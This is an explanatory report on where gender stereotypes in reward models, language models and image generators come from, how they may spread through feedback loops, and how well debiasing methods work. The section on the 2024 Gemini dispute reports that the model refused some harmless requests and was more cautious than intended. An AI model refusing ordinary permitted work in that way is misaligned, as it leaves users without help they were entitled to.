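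The other test, WinoGender, compares sentences that differ only in whether the pronoun is male or female. The five models did not all favour the same gender. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in about 65 per cent and InternLM2-7B in about 60 per cent. The other two had no clear preference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that such preferences are mostly specific to individual training runs, since a bias shared across the preference data should have pushed all the models the same way. The result also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to complete the text, Skywork-8B favoured the male version in only about 61 per cent of pairs.

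One model, ArmoRM-8B, had almost no preference on WinoGender but the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat this as a disagreement between two tests of the same bias, but the tests may measure different things. A reward model that always scored "she" higher for nurses and secretaries and "he" higher for engineers and plumbers would follow the stereotype in every case. Yet over a balanced set of occupations, it would favour each gender half the time and appear neutral. The WinoGender totals measure a general preference for women or men, which would affect the overall share of women in a model's output. StereoSet is closer to measuring the association that ranks occupations from most female to most male.

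Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured only the reward models' scores and did not use the models to train anything. Several of the models were built from the same earlier models or share data, so 12 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were unrelated.

Su and colleagues also found stereotypes in two reward models, which associated women with kitchens and men with garages. When they compared the base version of Llama 3 8B with the post-trained version, women's share had improved for some places, but the main associations remained. The text, reward models and language models in the study did not all belong to the same system, so it can't show that the association passed from one to the next.

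### How a difference in scores changes the answers

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a recent Skywork reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a man than when it described a woman.

That gap alone might do no harm. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the training program compares each answer's score only with the scores of the others. If every answer about a man scores three points higher, the extra points cancel out. The harm comes when the reward model ranks the answers differently for men and women. In a made-up example, two people ask for career advice.

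| Person in the prompt | Score of a warm, encouraging answer | Score of a direct list of steps | Answer that training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 | 1 | Warm |
| Man | 4 | 5 | Direct |

The training program never compares the two rows, so it does not detect that the model is learning to give a woman encouragement and a man instructions. Each answer may be good by itself, so a rater who saw only one of the requests would have no reason to object.

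Demir and colleagues report that ordinary training of this kind improves answers overall but widens the differences in quality between demographic groups. Their measurements cover race as well as gender, so the result isn't specific to women and men.

### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already absorbed stereotypes from its pretraining data. The reward model can therefore favour stereotypes even if it did not learn them from raters.

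Christian and colleagues tested how much of a reward model's behaviour comes from the pretrained model it is built from. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. Models built from Google's Gemma tended to rank words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while those built from Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. Two models from the same developer differed in this way even though they were trained on the same preferences.

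They then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the beginning and narrowed quickly, but it never closed with about 77,000 comparisons. It took around 100,000 to bring Gemma and Llama close together, and reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed.

The study did not measure gender stereotypes, but its two groups of words are related to them. Psychologists call these values communion and agency, and Chen and colleagues summarise earlier research on reference letters which found that language models described women in more communal terms and men in more agentic ones. The main lesson is that a reward model's scores alone won't show whether a stereotype came from raters, pretraining or both. The two reward models that Su and colleagues tested, for example, were built from Llama 3, so the kitchens and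 garages may have come from Llama's pretraining.

Preference data can also outweigh what a model inherits from pretraining. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of Reddit comments, treating the one with more upvotes as the preferred comment. They then put "I am a woman." before one copy of a comment and "I am a man." before another, and checked which copy scored higher. A reward model trained on a legal advice forum gave the woman's copy the higher score about 90 per cent of the time. The added sentence could even outweigh the quality of the advice. Without it, the model's scores matched Reddit users' votes on 79 per cent of pairs, but when the researchers added "I am a woman." to the comment with fewer upvotes in each pair, the match fell to about 61 per cent.

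Before this training, the language models' preferences varied. Afterwards, all the models the researchers analysed favoured the woman's copy on each of four forums, which is good evidence that the preference came from the Reddit data. With a different dataset, in which the answers came from a machine, the reward models scored the copy without any such sentence highest, and the gap between their scores for women and men was much smaller.

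The Reddit result is an odd example of human conditioning. Men are, if anything, a slight majority of Reddit's users, and the usual stereotype would hardly favour women as sources of legal advice. Few real comments begin with "I am a woman.", so the reward models may have been responding to something that often accompanies such statements, such as a personal story. Nobody could have guessed the direction of the bias from who the voters were.

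### Whether raters cause the stereotypes

Biased raters could make a model more stereotyped. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Constitutions to Control* by deliberately adding bias to preference data from an AI model. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers randomly reversed some of the comparisons that favoured the recommendation against the stereotype, and raised the probability of reversal from one version of the experiment to the next. They trained ordinary reward models on each version and used them to choose the answers for training a language model.

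The more comparisons the researchers reversed, the more often the finished model recommended the stereotyped job. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training, so the model had apparently learned something more general than which jobs to suggest. Results were similar for language models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba.

This experiment shows that biased comparisons are enough to produce biased output, but it does not show that real raters make biased comparisons. Real raters seldom choose between a job for women and a job for men. They compare answers that differ in accuracy, length and tone, and a stereotype might affect only a few of their decisions. To measure the raters' influence, researchers would need to compare groups of raters with different beliefs about gender, as with labellers, but none of these studies did so.

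Human raters probably didn't create the order of occupations, because it was already present in OLMo 3's base model, before any preference training, and the later stages mostly preserved it. Raters are not much more likely to have caused the rise in the share of women, at least in this model. Most of that rise came when the model was trained on example answers, and the later preference data relied on a rule and on GPT-4.1 instead of human raters. People's judgements may have influenced OLMo 3 indirectly, if raters had shaped GPT-4.1 or the models that wrote the example answers, but that would be hard to trace.

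Raters and developers may contribute to stereotypes more by leaving them uncorrected than by introducing them. The best reward models avoid racial stereotypes but still favour gender ones, even though both are common in the text that language models learn from. This may be because people preparing preference data notice and reject a racial stereotype more readily than a story in which the nurse is a woman. If so, the gender stereotype comes from pretraining and remains because people seldom see it as a mistake.

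## How outputs affect people's beliefs and later training data

When developers leave a stereotype uncorrected, it reaches the people who use their systems. Those users may come to believe it, or act on it in what they write, what they photograph and whom they hire. If developers train new models on the results, the stereotype could grow stronger each time. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) suggest such a cycle between society, AI and its users in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*.

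The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others. Experiments show that skewed pictures can change people's beliefs and choices, at least for a few days, and that training on model-made data can increase a model's bias. But none of the studies below checked whether people who had seen skewed output then produced more stereotyped material, so that step is an inference. Skewed output can also reach later training data without changing anyone's beliefs, for example when someone posts a generated picture of a male engineer on the web.

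### How pictures change beliefs

Vlasceanu and Amodio first tested whether image search results reflect a country's gender inequality. They searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Men made up a larger share in countries with more gender inequality. Three months later, they found the same pattern in 52 countries, with a correlation of 0.50, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in men's share of the results. That share was about 90 per cent for Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half for Iceland and Finland.

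They then showed 130 Americans pictures with these two gender ratios. The pictures illustrated four trades that few Americans know, including peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter). Each participant saw mostly men in some trades and equal numbers of women and men in others. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants said whether a worker in each trade was more likely to be a man or a woman.

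At the start, participants chose "woman" less than 40 per cent of the time. After seeing the pictures, they chose it 58 per cent of the time for trades with balanced pictures and 31 per cent for trades with mostly male ones. The mostly male pictures made no statistically significant difference, probably because participants had already assumed that these workers were men.

Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant for a job in each trade. The published test results imply that they picked the woman about 64 per cent of the time after seeing balanced pictures and 39 per cent after seeing mostly male ones. A statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of this difference to changed beliefs about the typical worker. However, participants had stated those beliefs just before choosing, and may have wanted their choices to be consistent with them.

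In another experiment, 137 people saw pictures of workers who were either 90 per cent men or 70 per cent women. This time the mostly male pictures strengthened the belief that the workers were men, but the mostly female pictures moved beliefs about three times as far in the other direction. In a separate experiment with 128 people, mostly female pictures again led participants to hire more women.

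These are large effects for a single look at some pictures, but the study's design probably made large effects more likely. Participants knew almost nothing about perukers, whereas people's beliefs about doctors also depend on the doctors they have met. Participants also answered the same question before and after seeing the pictures, so some may have guessed the study's purpose. For occupations in general, *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 finding that image search results shifted people's estimates of gender shares by only about 7 per cent.

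Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested whether such effects last and whether text has the same effect as pictures. They had 450 participants search for occupations in Google Images, occupations in Google News, or, as a control, random objects. Participants then rated which gender they associated with various occupations. The image group showed more gender bias than either of the other groups, according to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*. Participants also sorted words into gender categories at speed and repeated the task three days later, when the image group's stereotypes were still stronger than the text group's, according to PetaPixel's *Google Image Search Results are ‘Amplifying Gender Stereotypes’* (2024).

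One likely reason is that a news story can mention a plumber without giving a gender, while a photograph of a plumber usually shows one. Guilbeault thinks pictures are also more memorable than text, calling them "very sticky, very potent". If so, image generators may influence beliefs more than chatbots do, even when their outputs are equally skewed.

None of these experiments followed people for longer than three days. People see such pictures all the time, so the effects could build up, but they could also level off once someone holds the belief. The experiments also used search results, and people may react differently to a picture they know a machine made.

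### Following biased hiring advice

A system that recommends candidates can affect who gets a job without changing anyone's beliefs. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 Americans, who chose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI system. The experiment varied the candidates' race, but all of them were men.

For each job, participants picked three of five résumés. Two of the five came from white men and two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Every remaining selection therefore contained two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

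Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants showed no significant preference. When the system recommended only one group for high-status jobs, that group had the majority in about 90 per cent of selections. Each selection was split two to one, so about 63 per cent of the chosen candidates came from the recommended group, compared with the 50 per cent expected if participants had no preference.

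Participants also followed milder advice closely. When the system favoured white men for high-status jobs about 74 per cent of the time, participants did so 75 per cent of the time. They were just as willing to follow advice that went against racial stereotypes. The advice influenced even some participants who considered it poor.

Recruiters would probably also follow advice that favoured men or women, but this study can't establish that. They might be quicker to notice that a system recommends only men. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing someone worse. They might have resisted a recommendation to hire a less qualified candidate.

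Even if recruiters followed such advice, whether women benefited would depend on the system. Several chatbots that score candidates have favoured women, whereas the résumé-ranking models in the University of Washington audit favoured women's names only 11 per cent of the time.

### From changed beliefs to new material

Changed beliefs can reach a later model only if people express them in something that developers collect. A person who has just seen pictures of male perukers might write a story about a male peruker, but Vlasceanu and Amodio asked participants only for judgements and choices. Hiring decisions would take longer to affect training data, because they would first have to change who does a job, and then how people write about and photograph it.

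Researchers could test this step by showing one group skewed pictures and another balanced ones, asking both to write stories or captions a week later, and counting the women and men in what they write. They could then train otherwise identical models on the two sets of texts.

Developers already use model output directly to train later models, as the Allen Institute for AI did when it used GPT-4.1's judgements to train OLMo 3. They may also collect such output from the web by accident.

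### How a small preference can grow

Suppose 60 per cent of the engineers in human-written text are men, and each model slightly exaggerates the majority in its training data. It raises the odds that an engineer is a man to the power 1.1, equivalent to using a temperature of about 0.91. The first model turns odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, into 1.5^1.1, or 1.56. It therefore makes 61 per cent of its engineers men, a change few users would notice.

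If each later model learns only from the output of the one before, the exponent applies again every time. After n generations the odds are

1.5^(1.1^n)

The table compares this with a case in which half the training data for each later model is new text written by humans, in which 60 per cent of the people mentioned are still men.

| Generation | Men, trained only on the previous model's output (%) | Men, trained on half output and half human text (%) |
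|---|---|---|
| Human text | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 5 | 66 | 62 |
| 10 | 74 | 62 |
| 20 | 94 | 62 |

Without new human text, a barely visible preference for men almost eliminates women engineers in 20 generations. Adding new human text counteracts this preference, and the share of men settles at about 62 per cent. This assumes that the models do not affect the people writing the new text. If those people's beliefs had shifted too, their text would counteract the preference less. The result therefore depends heavily on how models affect what people write, which has not been tested.

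### Experiments with model-made data

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, measured this kind of drift in the photograph collection from which Zhao and colleagues took their cooking example. They chose activities, such as cooking, in which most of the people were women. They first trained a model on 50,000 photographs labelled by people. In each round, they added 5,000 photographs, 80 per cent labelled by the current model and the rest by people, and retrained the model from scratch.

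Women made up 70 per cent of the people in the human labels. Their share rose to 90 per cent in the first model's labels and 97 per cent after 16 rounds of feedback, so 20 points of the 27-point increase appeared before any feedback. When people labelled half the new photographs, the final figure was 95 per cent. Activities with mostly men also became more male. All the photographs were real, and only the labels came from a model.

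Taori and Hashimoto also worked out how far such a process can go. Suppose a model's output never differs from its training data by more than δ, and each round adds m examples with human labels and k with model labels. The total drift from the original human labels then can't exceed

δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is 20 points and people supply half the labels, the limit is 40 points, which offers no protection here because the share of women could rise only 30 points before reaching 100 per cent. But a model that samples in the proportions it has learned has a δ close to zero and should stay close to the original data. Chatbots usually sample their words, so they may drift less than programs that always choose the most likely label.

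Results have been more extreme for faces generated from scratch. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained a series of image generators, each on faces made by the one before. When the series began with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the less common gender eventually disappeared. With FairFace, a set designed to be balanced by race and gender, the gender balance held, although the pictures deteriorated badly. The CelebA faces became useless for training other programs within five generations, so a developer would probably notice the problem. Mixing in real photographs greatly slowed the decline.

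Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied associations in text instead of headcounts. They repeatedly trained a small language model on short professional biographies it had written. In the main version, the model wrote each biography by continuing the opening words of a real one, and those words would often have indicated the person's gender. After each round, the model read real biographies of women and men and had to choose each person's occupation from two options.

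The typical gap between the model's accuracy for women and for men rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points over five rounds, but stayed between about 11 and 13 points with repeated training on human text. As the gap widened, the model relied more on gender as a clue to a person's job. At first it recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and by the end 43 points more often.

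Other results from the same study are less alarming. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 points but then fell to 13.5. In the main version, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on a standard gender test fell from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent over the five rounds. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities decline. But the largest jump in bias came in the fourth round, by which time the model's score on a general knowledge test had already fallen from 42 to about 34 per cent.

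Training on AI-generated pictures doesn't always make later models more biased. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced 20 to 100 per cent of the real pictures in two collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion, then trained new models on them. Gender bias fell on some measures and showed no clear trend on others. The researchers suggest that the original collections may have been as skewed as the generated pictures, and that blurred faces made gender harder to learn.

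Another reason may be that the researchers used the original captions as prompts. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion exaggerates very little when its prompts match its training captions. People who generate pictures for the web often leave gender out of their prompts, so their pictures could be more skewed. The experiment also covered only one round of replacement, and in the table above, one round makes hardly any difference.

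Repeatedly prompting a model with its own output is different from retraining it on that output. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues had a small model write new instructions from its own earlier ones for three generations, without retraining it. On one measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when it started low and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when it started high, so the output seemed to be moving towards the model's usual level. However, the number of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations rose when bias started at a low or medium level and hardly changed when it started high, so the evidence for a stable level is weak.

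### When output contradicts the stereotype

The same process could weaken stereotypes, since Vlasceanu and Amodio's balanced pictures and Wilson and colleagues' counter-stereotypical advice both shifted people's choices. But no experiment described here tested whether counter-stereotypical output changes people's beliefs and, through them, a later model.

Current language models could weaken some gender stereotypes and strengthen others. In the illustrative figures for stories by OLMo 3 after post-training, women were 52 per cent of engineers, 97 per cent of secretaries and 3 per cent of carpenters. Readers of these stories might become more used to women engineers while seeing almost no male secretaries or female carpenters. If later models learned only from these stories and exaggerated each majority by the same small amount as in the table, women would be 55 per cent of engineers after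 ten generations of models. Fewer than one in a thousand secretaries would be men, and fewer than one in a thousand carpenters would be women.

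## Methods for reducing stereotypes and how well they work

Developers can try to reduce a stereotype by changing the training data, the model's learned weights, its post-training, or the instructions it receives in use. Each attempt is also a partial test of where the stereotype came from. Success at a later stage is weaker evidence of the cause than success with the data, because telling an image generator to draw more women can change its pictures regardless of why it drew men.

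### Swapping genders in the training text

In counterfactual data augmentation, a program adds gender-reversed copies of sentences to the training data. Trhlik and colleagues used this method in their experiment with small models, where the copies held back the growth of bias. The program finds the gendered words in a sentence and replaces each one with its counterpart:

- Original: "The nurse told him that she had left her keys in his car."
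- Copy: "The nurse told her that he had left his keys in her car."

Even in a short sentence, the correct replacement depends on grammar. Here "her" goes with "keys" and becomes "his", but in "the engineer thanked her" it would have to become "him".

In the earlier example, "she" followed "the nurse said that" 90 times and "he" 10 times. Adding the copies brings both counts to 100, so the model's average loss is smallest when it gives each pronoun a probability of 50 per cent.

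Developers can also apply the method to a finished model by continuing its pretraining on swapped text. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) did this with BERT and several similar models in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. They measured bias by the probabilities a model gave to gendered words when it filled a gap in a sentence about a profession. In the smaller version of BERT, the bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and the score for "his" and "her" fell from 2.51 to 0.36. The models did about as well as before on other language tasks. But the test closely resembles the new training text, so the scores may not predict how a model would describe a nurse in a story.

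Swapping words can produce sentences that are false or very unlikely, such as "he gave birth to his second child". It is also harder in languages where gender affects more than pronouns. In Spanish, for example, every word changes when "la enfermera cansada" (the tired nurse) becomes "el enfermero cansado".

Trhlik and colleagues also tested a more flexible version, in which a second model rewrote the text and randomly changed references to gender and race. This reduced bias more than adding copies did, and slightly improved the model's general language ability. Adding copies slowed learning at first, although the model nearly caught up later. The researchers think the rewriting helped because it made the sentences more varied.

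In another experiment, they removed offensive text without changing the genders. Removing the toxic or hateful sentences, about 3.4 per cent of the total, reduced bias considerably, while removing the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the offensive sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases. The results suggest that models learn bias from how texts describe people as well as from how often they mention them. However, the bias score also covered stereotypes about race and other characteristics, so the effect on gender bias alone could be smaller.

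The success of swapping, particularly before training begins, is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from their data. Trhlik and colleagues found another sign that models learn stereotypes as they learn language. Models with a better command of language also tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard models. Developers therefore can't expect a stereotype to disappear just because the next model is more capable.

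### Balancing captioned pictures

Swapping words doesn't work for photographs, so developers who want a balanced set usually change how often a model trains on each one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed a method that corrects representation and association bias, as defined earlier, in the data for CLIP. It looks for weights that meet the developer's targets while changing the collection as little as possible.

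For example, a developer could weight the text with 850 male and 150 female engineers so that women make up half of all the people and half of the engineers, while the total numbers of people and engineers stay the same.

| Group | Original count | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women engineers | 150 | 3.33 | 500 |
| Men engineers | 850 | 0.59 | 500 |
| Other women | 39,850 | 1.24 | 49,500 |
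| Other men | 59,150 | 0.84 | 49,500 |

Engineers are now 1 per cent of the women and 1 per cent of the men, so both kinds of bias are zero. But each woman engineer counts more than three times. In an occupation with very few women, a few photographs would have to represent all of them, and the model might learn the details of those pictures instead of anything general about the job.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that balancing tended to make CLIP better at classifying pictures, but could make it worse at matching pictures with captions. They avoided this loss by using a newer model of the same type and filtering out poor-quality data. Balancing then raised classification accuracy on a standard test from 77 to 77.5 per cent, and the share of pictures for which the model's top five captions included the right one from 86 to 87 per cent.

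They also introduced balanced data late in training, after the model had learned from unbalanced data. This worked well against the representation bias but less well against the associations. Similarly, OLMo 3's post-training raised the share of women overall but left the occupations in much the same order. These results suggest that unequal representation alone does not produce the stereotypes.

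Even a perfectly balanced collection of training images may not produce balanced pictures, because captions mention gender more often for some people than for others. Developers would have to balance the captions as well.

### Removing a gender direction

A developer who can't afford to train a model again can change the numbers it has learned. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed this for word embeddings in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They took pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", subtracted one vector from the other, and used the differences to find a common direction, g, with a length of 1. They then removed that direction from each word that should be neutral:

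w′ = w − (w · g) g

The product w · g measures how far the word's vector w points in the gender direction. After the subtraction, w′ · g is zero, so "nurse" points no more towards "she" than towards "he". The researchers left words such as "mother" and "king" unchanged, because gender is part of their meaning.

To test the result, the researchers used the embeddings to generate analogies like the one in the paper's title and asked online workers to judge them. The workers considered 19 per cent of the top 150 analogies stereotyped before the change and 6 per cent afterwards.

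Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the method mostly hides the bias. A made-up example with three numbers per word shows why. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.4, 0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.8, 0.1) |
| Receptionist | (0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
| Engineer | (−0.4, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.8) |

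The first number is now zero for all three, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". Anyone who knows that receptionists are stereotypically women can guess the same about nurses.

Gonen and Goldberg found that gender associations could still be detected in word embeddings after correction. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with men in the original embedding and the 500 most strongly associated with women. A program then sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity, without any information about gender. The groups matched the original division for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction. Another program, trained to predict a word's original gender association from its corrected vector, was right for 89 per cent of words it had not seen.

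This failure suggests that a model learns a gender association from many contexts, including the other words that appear with both "nurse" and "receptionist", and does not store it in one place, separate from the rest of a word's meaning. An experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues is consistent with this. Models kept much of their knowledge of a fact after the researchers had replaced the documents that stated it directly.

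However, a recoverable association doesn't necessarily affect what a model writes. Trhlik and colleagues note that researchers have found only a limited correlation between bias inside models and bias in the tasks they perform. Some associations are also useful. Hossain and colleagues mention the criticism that the 2016 method removes gender even in fields where it matters, which could include medicine.

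Later methods, such as iterative nullspace projection, repeat the removal. This method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats both steps until new classifiers can do little better than guess. Trhlik and colleagues applied it to BERT and two small models. It reduced bias in all three, but one of the small models lost some of its language ability. More complex classifiers can often still recover gender afterwards, because the method removes only information that a linear classifier can find.

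Hossain and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues tested two ways to reduce gender bias in a program built on ELMo, an early language model. Adding gender-swapped text to the program's training data reduced bias effectively. Combining each sentence's representation with that of its gender-swapped version when the program was run helped mainly in simple cases.

### Training on examples or on preferences

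Developers can use example answers or preference pairs to correct a stereotype in post-training. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) compared these and other methods on a narrow task. The model had to complete an opening such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. A sentence passed if it contained at least one of ten words about assertiveness, such as "confident", and at least one of ten about warmth, such as "caring". Mahesh reasoned that a fair description combines both traits, because stereotypes assign assertiveness to men and warmth to women.

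| Method | What it did | Sentences that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Example training | Trained Llama 3.1 8B on 750 sentences with both kinds of word | 99.87 |
| Preference training | Trained Llama 3.1 8B on 750 pairs in which only the preferred text had both kinds | About 4.5 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removed gender directions from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 |
| Forced wording | Made GPT-2 Large include both kinds of word | 100 |

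Forcing the wording guaranteed success but made the sentences repetitive. It produced only 13 of the 100 possible word pairs, with many variations on "confident and caring", whereas example training produced all 100.

Mahesh concludes that preference training fails at this kind of task, because a comparison tells a model which text is better but not that a good text must meet two requirements. The loss that both this study and a rival one used gives some support to that argument:

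−log σ(β [log(new probability of A / old probability of A) − log(new probability of B / old probability of B)])

A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Suppose that A and B each start with a probability of 1 per cent, and that training reduces A to 0.5 per cent and B to 0.05 per cent. The loss falls even though A is now half as likely. The probability taken from A and B goes to other answers, which might contain neither kind of word. After preference training, 66 per cent of the sentences contained neither.

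But "fails" is too strong. Three untreated models, including GPT-4o, produced almost no sentences with both kinds of word, and only 13 to 20 per cent of their sentences had at least one kind. After preference training, 34 per cent did. Mahesh didn't include an untreated Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The comparison also favoured example training, which used a learning rate four times that of preference training, so each step could change the model more. Its examples also came from 18 templates filled with the same 20 words the test looked for.

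Most importantly, the test counted words, not genders, so a model could pass every time while making all its nurses women. The results therefore show which method teaches a model to follow a rule about wording, but they show very little about gender stereotypes.

Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. The task was to rewrite biased Chinese sentences without otherwise changing their meaning. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.218 without either kind of training, 0.248 after training on examples and 0.286 with preference training. Each preference pair contained a person's rewrite as the better version and a worse one written by GPT-4, which kept the bias, distorted the meaning, or both.

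The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because preference training can refine what a model already does but is a poor way to teach it something new. Cheng and colleagues first trained their model on examples, so it could already produce reasonable rewrites when preference training began. Mahesh started with preference training, using a model that may hardly ever have written the kind of sentence the task required.

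Cheng's scores measure how many words and phrases a rewrite shares with a human one, so a rewrite could match nearly all of them and still keep the one word that made the sentence biased. The scores also depended heavily on the training pairs. When trained on an existing set of debiasing preferences designed for other tasks, Qwen scored only 0.223, barely better than the untreated model.

Later work by Gaebler and colleagues confirms that preferences can shift gender associations, at least in the wrong direction, and that the effect can spread to other topics. Corrections might spread too, but the evidence from current models isn't encouraging. Post-training has raised the share of women in stories about work, yet the same kinds of model make almost all their talking animals male or neutral.

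Post-training can correct a stereotype it didn't cause, because later training can outweigh what the model learned from its earlier data. The correction is most reliable in situations that resemble the new examples.

### Asking for something different

Users can correct a stereotype themselves by stating what they want. Stable Diffusion, for example, almost always drew the gender that a caption specified.

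A general request for balance is harder to satisfy. If a user asks for one mechanic at a time and adds "show women and men equally", the generator has no record of the earlier pictures and may show the more likely gender every time. A program can instead keep count of the genders shown, or add "woman" to a random half of the requests. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a similar correction for its image generator DALL·E 2, which applied when a request described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

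In 2023, outside researchers Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues found that image generators still produced stereotypes despite such safeguards, and even when users explicitly asked for pictures that went against the stereotypes. Adding "woman" to a request changes who is in the picture, but the clothes, the setting and the person's age may still follow the stereotype. For text, Mahesh cites work by Elaine Wan and Kai-Wei Chang that found prompts to be an unreliable way to reduce differences in how language models describe women and men.

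In June 2026 UN Women promoted *The 3Cs Playbook* (2026), a guide that relies heavily on such instructions. The Unstereotype Alliance, an advertising industry group that UN Women convenes, produced it with contributors including Mars, Unilever and Microsoft. The guide recommends that marketers choose inclusive reference material, write detailed prompts, and have people review the results. UN Women reports that only 51 per cent of marketers have people test AI-generated advertising before release.

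Some of the guide's advice is sound. For example, it recommends that marketers compare outputs in batches, because they can only notice that nine out of ten generated nurses are women by looking at many outputs together. It also recommends taking the most care with material that portrays people and that the public will see.

Some of the Unstereotype Alliance's advice to marketers is mistaken. The Alliance tells them that "if you don't mention it in your prompt, AI won't consider it", but the evidence suggests that a generator given no gender fills one in from its training. The Alliance also recommends asking an AI tool about the gaps in its training data. A chatbot normally has no access to a record of that data, so its answer may be plausible but wrong.

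The guide shows nurses drawn by two versions of Google's Gemini, from 2025 and 2026, and credits the newer pictures to a more inclusive training set without giving a source. Google could equally have changed the post-training or added hidden instructions, and it is impossible to tell from two sets of pictures which explanation is right.

### The Gemini dispute

A general correction can go wrong, as it did publicly with Google's Gemini in February 2024. Soon after Google added an image generator to the chatbot, users shared pictures it had made of female popes, Black founders of the United States, and German soldiers from 1943 who were Black or Asian. The Verge asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got pictures that included women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Some users also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people.

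Most of the anger was about race. Conservative critics accused Google of putting its politics ahead of accuracy, while others objected that images of a racially mixed German army hid what the Nazis had done. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February. It began to restore the feature that August using a newer image model, starting with paying subscribers.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the details of the tuning. Users who asked Gemini about its instructions reported that it added words for gender and ethnicity to their prompts.

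If that is how it worked, the errors are easy to understand. A rule that adds "woman" to half of all requests for one person will make half the doctors women, but it will also make half the popes women. To avoid this, the software has to recognise when a request already implies the person's gender. "Pope" is an easy case, but "a surgeon in Victorian London" is harder, because there were a few women surgeons.

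The episode shows that a developer's decision can override a very strong association in the data, since hardly any photographs of a pope can have shown a woman. Developers therefore have considerable control over the output, even when they did not cause the stereotype. The episode tells us little about why image generators draw doctors as men.

### Which proportion should a model aim for?

Even if Google's image generator had not drawn female popes, people could still have disagreed about how often it should show software developers as women. In the United States, 20.3 per cent of software developers are women. If 1,000 people each ask for a picture of a software developer, the generator could draw 203 women to match that share, 500 to represent women and men equally, or some other number.

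The best case for equal shares, or 500 women, is that the request gives no reason to prefer either gender. A developer can apply this rule in any country without looking up statistics. It also treats users alike, since everyone has the same chance of seeing a woman or a man. Balanced pictures can also affect hiring choices. Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants chose a female applicant more often after looking at balanced pictures of an unfamiliar trade. On this view, a picture of an imaginary worker can't be inaccurate, because it isn't a statement about the labour force.

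Supporters of using labour-force shares would reply that people learn about the world from pictures. A pupil who sees equal numbers of women and men in software might conclude that women face no obstacles there. Drawing 203 women would not hide that inequality, and would tie the output to a published statistic instead of a company's opinion. But matching the statistics could help perpetuate the inequality, and a proportion can't determine whether a single picture should show a woman or a man.

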